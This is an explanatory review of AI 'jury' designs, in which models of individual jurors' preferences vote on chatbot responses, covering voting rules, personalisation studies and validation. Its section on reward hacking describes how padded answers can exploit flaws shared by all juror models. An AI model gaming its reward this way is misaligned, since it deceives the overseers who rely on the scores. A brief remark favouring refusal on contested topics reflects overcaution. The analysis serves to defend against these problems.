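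Participants talked to all four chatbots side by side in four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They chose the best opening response, continued the conversations, then rated each chatbot from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for it.

| Chatbot | Best opening response | Rating compared with ordinary model | Weekly payment compared with ordinary model |
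|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on people's preferences clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on whose preferences they were. When participants chose between the two tuned models' opening responses, they picked the individually tuned model's response 53 percent of the time, which was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). The 1.5-point difference in ratings was significant (p = 0.035), but the models didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversation (p = 0.31).

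Even this small lead may not come from modelling the individual. The two tuned models differed in their training method as well as in the personal component. No participant talked to a chatbot with somebody else's personal component, a test that would have shown whether it mattered whose component was used. Response length probably doesn't explain the lead, since both tuned models wrote opening responses of about 355 characters. The individually tuned model also kept more of its advantage over the ordinary model than the pooled one did after adjusting for length.

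Changes in participants' preferences probably explain little of the result. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their views, although almost half made some edits. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they raise.

PRISM-X tested tuned language models, so its result does not carry over directly to juror models, which are reward models and only have to recognise a better response, not write one. A language model might learn that someone dislikes hedging, for example, and still write poor unhedged answers. But both kinds of model depend on inferring a person's tastes from the same few ratings, and neither study found much benefit from doing so.

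### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, given the participant's demographics and what they had written about their values and how AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked the four chatbots, in one version after reading the participant's real conversations and in the other after holding its own.

For comparison, the researchers measured how well the participants' ratings predicted their own rankings of the same four chatbots.

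| Source of the prediction | Correct favourite |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The better simulation closed about a third of the gap between chance and the participants' own consistency of 68.8 percent. That figure is a rough benchmark rather than a strict ceiling. People gave both answers in the same session, so it doesn't capture changes of mind over days, but it does include inconsistencies between rating and ranking.

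As a group, the simulations closely matched the human participants. Estimates of the chatbots' overall strength from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with estimates from the human rankings. Organisers who checked only whether their juror models matched a jury's overall preferences could therefore approve models that were wrong about most individuals.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which the chatbots were listed. It ranked the first chatbot best in 33.8 percent of the trials based on real conversations and in 44.9 percent of the others, compared with 24.1 percent for humans. GPT-4o is an old model and the prompt was simple, so current systems may do better, but they would still need to be tested against individuals' choices.

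### Other evidence from 2026

Papers on several newer methods report gains on real people's data. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its judgement and uses scoring criteria from similar users. On preferences from Chatbot Arena and PRISM users, it beat the previous best result by an average of 2.77 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep LoRe's weighted sum but also learn the starting weights. They train these weights so that a few steps of fitting work well for any user, with extra emphasis on the users who are hardest to predict. They report consistent improvements over other methods.

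These gains are encouraging, but a new method can beat an old one for reasons unrelated to the individual, such as judging responses better in general. For a jury, the useful comparison is between the same model with and without the person's information. The strongest positive result from such a comparison still comes from the study of how similar faces look, in which 20 judgements from each person raised accuracy by about six points. It shows that personal weights can predict real people's judgements, at least when the task uses only one kind of stimulus.

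Individual models have also had some success with text that real people wrote. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a language model generate 64 candidate texts for each task, such as a headline by a particular journalist. A small network then used the person's past writing to choose among them. On all nine datasets, its choices shared more wording with what the person had actually written than the choices of four general reward models did. The general models captured at most 23 percent of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. This is good evidence that a selector can learn to match reference texts, but there was no human study, and people may prefer to read answers that are nothing like their own writing.

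Results based on human judgement are less encouraging. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about 47 users from their real chatbot conversations and asked three annotators which facts should affect the answers to new prompts. Each annotator judged about 20 percent of the facts relevant, while language models chose 40 to 60 percent. When five language models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant, the annotators rated 54.6 percent of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

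The researchers also trained reward models on these ratings, but the predictions correlated at only about 0.3 with the human scores. The annotators agreed with one another about as weakly, at 0.325, so the ratings were a noisy target. The annotators were also judging on behalf of users they didn't know, who might have rated the answers differently. The study therefore tests how well personalisation convinces people other than the user.

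*Personalized RewardBench* avoids noisy ratings by having a language model write one response that meets a person's criteria and one that violates them. Reward models given no information about the person already did well on these pairs, and adding the person's past questions directly to the prompt made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

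In a further test of the benchmark, six reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, to check whether accuracy on pairs predicts how well a model chooses from a longer list, as a jury needs it to do. The models' ranking by pairwise accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking by the quality of their picks. For the earlier Chatbot Arena and PRISM benchmarks, the correlation was 0.09. Six models are too few to estimate such a correlation well, and quality was measured by the new benchmark's own criteria, which favours that benchmark. Even so, a model with good pairwise accuracy may still choose poorly from a list.

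### A validation checklist

Organisers can't properly validate one juror's model with a handful of questions. If the juror model and the population direction disagree on 20 percent of test questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.2/*n*) for *n* questions, which is 10 percentage points for 20 questions. Pooling 30 questions from each of 30 jurors reduces it to 1.5 points, small enough to detect an average gain of 3 points across the jury. This would be enough to judge whether the method works in general, but not whether it works for a particular juror. Answering 30 questions would also take more than half of the 50 comparisons a juror can make in an hour, so the organisers should plan a separate session for testing.

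Before letting the models vote, they should:

1. Format chosen and rejected responses identically, then try to predict the winner from punctuation and length alone. If that works, find out whether the jurors or the data processing produced the pattern.
2. Hold out whole prompts or conversations, so that no response appears in both the training data and the test data.
3. Repeat some questions a few days later to estimate each juror's consistency, and investigate any accuracy above the resulting ceiling.
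4. Compare the juror models with a population direction that uses the same features and training data.
5. Swap models between jurors on questions that they all answered. Accuracy should fall, especially where the jurors disagreed.
6. Plant artificial preferences of decreasing strength in the real data to find the weakest one that the method can detect.
7. Ask the jurors themselves to choose from full lists of candidate responses from the system they will oversee, and compare their favourites with their models' favourites.
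8. Report results for each juror as well as the average, and give particular attention to jurors who often disagree with the majority.

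## How errors in juror models change the jury's decision

A wrong juror model doesn't always change the jury's decision, because the other models can outvote it. Whether they do depends on the voting rule and on whether the models make the same mistakes. Both factors are easy to see in Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, the system Freedman describes, because every step from prompt to winner is explicit.

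### From a prompt to a winner

One of Freedman's test questions is whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. A language model writes ten candidate answers that appeal to different moral values. Every answer has a score from −2 to 2 on each of six reward features: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The table shows the weighted sums for three of the answers, using the average weights Freedman gave to three kinds of juror.

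| Juror | "No": heaven set men over women | "Gradual": extend the vote in orderly steps | "Full": the same rights, without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalist | 7.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| 20th-century liberal | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 21st-century progressive | −3.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

Each ballot lists only the order of the answers. Suppose these three answers are the only candidates, and a jury of 30 has 12 members who vote like the traditionalist, 8 like the liberal and 10 like the progressive. Four common voting rules then give three different winners.

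| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The most first places wins | No, with 12 |
| Instant-runoff | The answer with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to their next choice, and this repeats until one answer has a majority | Full, by 18 to 12 |
| Borda | Each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second | Gradual, with 38 points |
| Copeland | The answer that wins the most head-to-head majority contests wins | Gradual, which beats both others |

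Near-duplicate answers can change the winner under some of these rules. If the list contained two near-copies of No, its 12 supporters might split evenly between them, and Full would win under plurality with 10 first places. Under instant-runoff, one copy would drop out and pass its ballots to the other, leaving the result unchanged. Under Borda, near-copies can help an answer. Adding two slightly worse paraphrases of Full gives Full 88 points and Gradual 78. Copeland still elects Gradual, which beats every version of its rivals, but near-copies can change the Copeland winner when the majorities form a cycle. Freedman uses instant-runoff as the main rule because exact copies cannot change its outcome.

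### Simulated juries from three centuries

Freedman's experiment used simulated jurors with hand-written values. Each century had two groups, such as traditionalists and reformists, and each juror's weights varied randomly around the group's average. The features were also set by hand, and two instances of Claude Opus 5 rated every answer on them. As Freedman acknowledges, the choice of a jury from a single century "largely follows by construction".

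Each simulated juror made 20 comparisons on other questions, with some random error, and the program fitted six weights to the results. The fitted models put 91 percent of pairs in the same order as the true weights for 16th-century jurors, 86 percent for 20th-century jurors and 90 percent for 21st-century jurors. A list of ten answers contains 45 pairs, so a typical ballot had about four to six pairs in the wrong order. Real jurors would probably be harder to model, since nobody could give the program the exact features they care about.

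For each question and population, Freedman recorded the most frequent winner among 200 juries of 30 under each rule. All four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three cases with ten jurors from each century. The table shows the mixed juries' most frequent winners and the share of juries in which each one won.

| Question | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda | Copeland |
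|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | No (55%) | No (67%) | Gradual (66%) | Gradual (66%) |
| Should husbands head the household? | Yes, by nature (47%) | Yes, by nature (41%) | Yes, if they provide and listen (70%) | Yes, if they provide and listen (80%) |
| Should the state try witches? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

On women's rights, changing the voting rule reversed the result. Few jurors ranked the Gradual option first, but nearly all found it tolerable, which helps it under Borda and Copeland but not under rules that start by counting first-place votes.

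Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse, but the evidence for this is thin. Rankings from two 20th-century jurors were almost uncorrelated (0.08 to 0.09), much like those in the mixed juries, yet the four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century juries. Among single-century juries, the rules disagreed only twice, both times for 21st-century juries, whose members were more alike.

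The experiment also barely tested the effect of near-copies. Freedman had deliberately included three versions of No, but the raters gave one of them an extra point for loyalty and otherwise scored all three the same. Every juror with a positive weight on loyalty therefore ranked that version above the other two, so the vote didn't split among them.

### Independent and shared errors

All of these votes used fitted weights, so the experiment doesn't show how many winners the fitting errors changed. A simpler case with two responses makes the effect of errors easier to see. Suppose 60 percent of jurors truly prefer A, and each juror model independently gets its juror's preference wrong 30 percent of the time. A's expected share of the vote is

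$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

If each juror model picks the wrong option with probability *e*, the majority's expected lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For example, if 18 of 30 jurors prefer A and *e* is 0.3, A's expected lead falls from 20 percentage points to 8. With only 30 jurors, random variation in the errors can easily erase a lead that small.

| Jurors | A wins | Tie | B wins |
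|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| 300 | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | less than 0.1% | 0.3% |

More jurors help because independent mistakes in favour of A and B balance out more closely, bringing the vote share nearer to its expected value. That expected value stays at 54 percent, but organisers who know the error rate is 30 percent can calculate the true share: (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.6.

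Now suppose every model follows the population direction, and this direction favours A. A gets 100 percent of the vote. The majority still wins, but the vote no longer reflects the 40 percent who prefer B, and even a jury of a million would give the same result. No correction can recover the minority's size from the vote, because a true split of 51–49 would also have produced a unanimous result. If the population direction favours B, every model votes for B even though the majority prefers A. This is a realistic worry because personal terms added nothing reliable to the predictions in Eldagla and colleagues' data.

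Models that miss a minority's preferences can change the decision under rules that give minorities some influence, even if A would win under majority rule either way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) analyses *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody can gain by misreporting. Under this rule, B would win 40 percent of the time if the models were accurate, but never if they all followed the population direction.

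Real errors are probably partly shared. If the deviations of any two models' votes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of A's share among *n* jurors is

$$\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right)}$$

In the toxicity test of jury learning, averaging ten people's predictions removed less error than it would have if the errors were independent, which implies a correlation ρ of roughly 0.1. With *e* at 0.3, the standard error would be 16.5 percentage points for 30 jurors and 14.5 for an unlimited number. If the deviations follow a bell curve, B would win about 40 percent of the time in both cases. Toxicity ratings are not comparisons of chatbot responses, so the correlation could be quite different for a real jury, but even a small correlation matters more than the number of jurors.

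### Which rules withstand errors

Even independent errors can overturn a majority if they affect one side more than the other. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* using the *Mallows model*, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. Under this model, predictions are more likely to swap responses that are next to each other in a juror's true ranking than responses at opposite ends.

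Suppose 100 jurors rank ten responses. Sixty rank A first and B second, and the other 40 rank B first and A last. If the models confuse neighbouring responses 30 percent of the time, they confuse first with last only 0.2 percent of the time. The models then give about 18 of A's 60 supporters a ballot that ranks B above A, but almost none of B's supporters a ballot that ranks A above B. B beats A by about 58 to 42, and a larger jury makes this wrong result more certain. With a large jury, plurality and instant-runoff also elect B.

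Kahng and colleagues prove that a large family of rules, including Copeland, can fail like this. For Borda, they prove that if one response leads another by enough points on the true ballots, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda made no mistakes at the three lowest noise levels, and at higher levels mistakes quickly became rarer as the true lead grew. This is part of why they chose Borda for their food-donation system.

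Borda's stability is less impressive in the example above. On the true ballots, A averages 5.4 points and B averages 8.4, so Borda would elect B over A, the majority's favourite, even with perfect models. Organisers who want majority rule would get the wrong response whether or not the models made errors. Those who think B is the better choice, because 60 jurors barely mind it and 40 dislike A intensely, should be happy with Borda and might even welcome the errors' effect on the other rules.

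*Distortion* puts this idea into numbers. It is the largest possible ratio between the average utility of the best option and that of the winner. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are close in utility, and proves the same upper limit for Borda and Copeland:

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The limit is about 2.2 when β is 1 and 5.1 when β is 5. By this worst-case standard, the proofs give no reason to choose Borda over Copeland. The limit rises as people become more consistent, because vote shares are then a weaker indication of how strongly they feel. Errors in juror models would have the same benefit as people's inconsistency only if they, too, occurred mainly in close choices.

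Instant-runoff protects against copies, but it can do worse at choosing a statement that a divided group can accept. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared voting rules on this task. It rated a rule worse when groups of voters had a stronger case for vetoing the winner, with larger groups entitled to veto more options. Among the standard rules, Borda did best, instant-runoff came next to last and plurality last. Borda also did best and plurality worst on preference data from outside the experiment.

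A sensible compromise is to merge near-duplicates before the vote and then use Borda or Copeland, though somebody has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one. Since the juror models have already produced the rankings, running all four rules takes almost no extra compute, and organisers could have people review the cases where the rules disagree.

Organisers might want to save computing by training a single reward model to imitate the jury. But a single model fitted to everyone's rankings can score B above A even if every ballot ranks A above B. None of the four rules can elect B in that case. Fitting the model to the majority's verdict on each pair doesn't solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that every rule that uses only these majority verdicts and returns a single weighted sum of fixed features sometimes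 overrides a unanimous preference.

### Matching the split without modelling anyone

If models of individuals lose the minority, another option is to model the disagreement directly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models that don't stand for particular people. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. When 60 percent prefer A, models with 60 percent of the weight should score A higher. For an approximate version, let *p* be the true share and *p̂* the models' share. The set is ε-calibrated if, averaged over prompts and pairs,

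$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - p)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The number of models needed depends on ε, not on the size of the population. With perfect models of *k* people drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 models are enough for an ε of 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. However, nobody has perfect models to draw from. The researchers prove that finding an exactly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for one prompt with all the true shares known.

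Halpern and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that trains one reward model on the recorded vote shares, trains the next on whatever error remains, readjusts the weights and repeats. It needs several people's judgements of the same pair of responses but no record of who made them. They trained eight models on each of four datasets. On new prompts, two to four models together had a lower error than any single model could achieve by picking a definite winner for every pair, and the improvement levelled off at around six. The models also ranked responses quite differently from one another.

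That benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because a model that must choose a definite winner has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. An ordinary pooled reward model that predicts a 60 percent chance that a juror prefers A has an error of zero. The results show that a few models can represent a split, which a voting rule needs, but they don't show that these models predict the split better than one pooled model would.

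Juror models can also match the population's split on every pair of responses and still get its rankings wrong. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but B is the favourite of half the population. Borda and Copeland use only the pairwise splits, so they pick the right winner if the set of juror models is perfectly calibrated. Plurality and instant-runoff depend on first places, so they could pick the wrong one. The researchers recommend collecting rankings or best-of-several choices, which capture more than pairwise comparisons do.

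They also prove that organisers can remove models with extreme preferences without losing too much calibration. The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. In one of the datasets, the average majority was only 63 percent, and there the theorem barely limits the loss. Removing outliers is also questionable for a jury, because a juror with unusual views has as much right to a vote as any other juror.

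The method is meant to train a separate chatbot on each reward model, which can lose some of the calibration. An appendix to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* explains that a trained chatbot doesn't always produce the response its reward model scores higher. If each chatbot produced the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time, a 60–40 split among the reward models would shrink to 55–45 among the chatbots. Using the reward models themselves as voters avoids this loss. On highly contested topics, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's disagreement.

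### Reward hacking against a jury

*Reward hacking* means getting high scores without real quality, for instance by padding an answer with impressive but empty detail. Freedman argues that a jury should resist this better than a single reward model, though the paper doesn't test the claim. The argument is that a trick that works on one juror model must also work on all the others.

Part of Freedman's argument is clearly right. A juror model with a bizarre flaw might give a bad response a score of 1,000, which would dominate an average. In a vote, the same flaw would only move the response to the top of one ballot out of 30. Freedman also points out that an inspector could notice a chatbot whose responses get high scores from a few juror models and low scores from the rest.

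But juror models built from shared features can share flaws. If a trick changes a response's features by Δ, juror *u*'s score changes by *w*_u · Δ, so the trick raises every juror's score if this number is positive for all of them. For example, three jurors might have weights on detail and warnings of (1, −1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.2). If padding makes the network that measures detail overestimate it, all three scores rise because all three jurors like detail. Their disagreement about warnings doesn't prevent this. Adding a fourth juror who dislikes detail would add only one vote against the padded response.

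A jury is therefore most vulnerable where its members agree, and fitted juries may agree more than people do. If the personal terms are close to zero, all 30 models respond to the same tricks as one pooled model. Similarly, because LoRe's weights are non-negative, a trick that raises every feature raises every juror's score. The formatting error in LoRe's code was an accidental example. A jury built on the resulting features would have voted unanimously for whichever response lacked brackets, so an inspector looking for a few models that gave unusually high scores would have missed the problem.

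Errors in juror models become more dangerous as the number of candidate responses grows. If 1 percent of the chatbot's responses contain a trick that makes every juror model rank them at the top, a list of ten includes at least one about 10 percent of the time, and a list of 100 about 63 percent of the time. Training the chatbot to win the jury's votes would be riskier still, because it would make successful tricks more common.

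Freedman also argues that the AI system only proposes candidates and the jury chooses. This limits the system's control, but under any voting rule, the jury can only choose from the responses the system proposes. To get more of the protection a diverse jury is meant to provide, organisers could compute different jurors' features with separately trained networks and keep one reward model out of the vote as a check.

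### Consent and appeal

Jurors who let models vote for them have agreed to a procedure, much as a shareholder can give a proxy instructions for a meeting. But a shareholder can find out how the proxy voted and choose another one, while a juror could not keep track of a model's votes on a million responses a day.

Consent also depends on the model resembling the juror. A juror may agree to let a model of their own preferences vote, but if the models follow the population direction, dissenters are counted with the majority without having agreed to it, and the tally looks like evidence that they approve. Freedman warns that "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes" if organisers choose the jury, questions and voting rule without enough openness or public input. Pairwise calibration avoids representing named people, but this also means nobody can object that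 their model misrepresented them.

A first step is to show people how a decision was made. In the food-donation system, a user who clicks on a recommended charity sees its average position in the predicted rankings of donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, along with features that make it stand out, such as a short drive. A chatbot could easily show its jurors' predicted rankings, but explaining them is harder when the features are learned and have no fixed meaning.

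The more important check is to return a sample of decisions to the real jurors without telling them how their models voted. In an hour, each juror could choose between the winner and the runner-up in 50 decisions. Even if the jury reversed none of them, the true reversal rate could be as high as 6 percent (with 95 percent confidence), or nearly 60,000 of a million daily responses. Some of the sampled decisions should include the full list of candidates, because the models may have ranked the jurors' favourite below the top two.

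Organisers should compare the models' vote counts with the real jurors', as well as the winners. In the earlier example, the models voted 30 to 0 where the 30 real jurors would split 18 to 12, and a check of winners alone would miss the error because the winner is the same. Real jurors are also inconsistent and could reverse a 16 to 14 decision by chance if they voted again, so organisers need to know how often such reversals happen.

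A random sample is needed to estimate how often the models are wrong, but it will contain few of the worst cases. So it makes sense to add some narrow votes, where independent errors are most likely to have changed the winner, and some unanimous ones, where shared errors are hardest to see.

Users and jurors could also appeal individual decisions to the real jury. The chatbot would usually have answered long before the jury met, so a successful appeal would mainly change later answers, for example by adding the jurors' new choices to their models' training data. Jurors should be able to withdraw their models. Those whose models represent them worst have the most reason to leave, so the organisers would have to recruit replacements with similar views to theirs.
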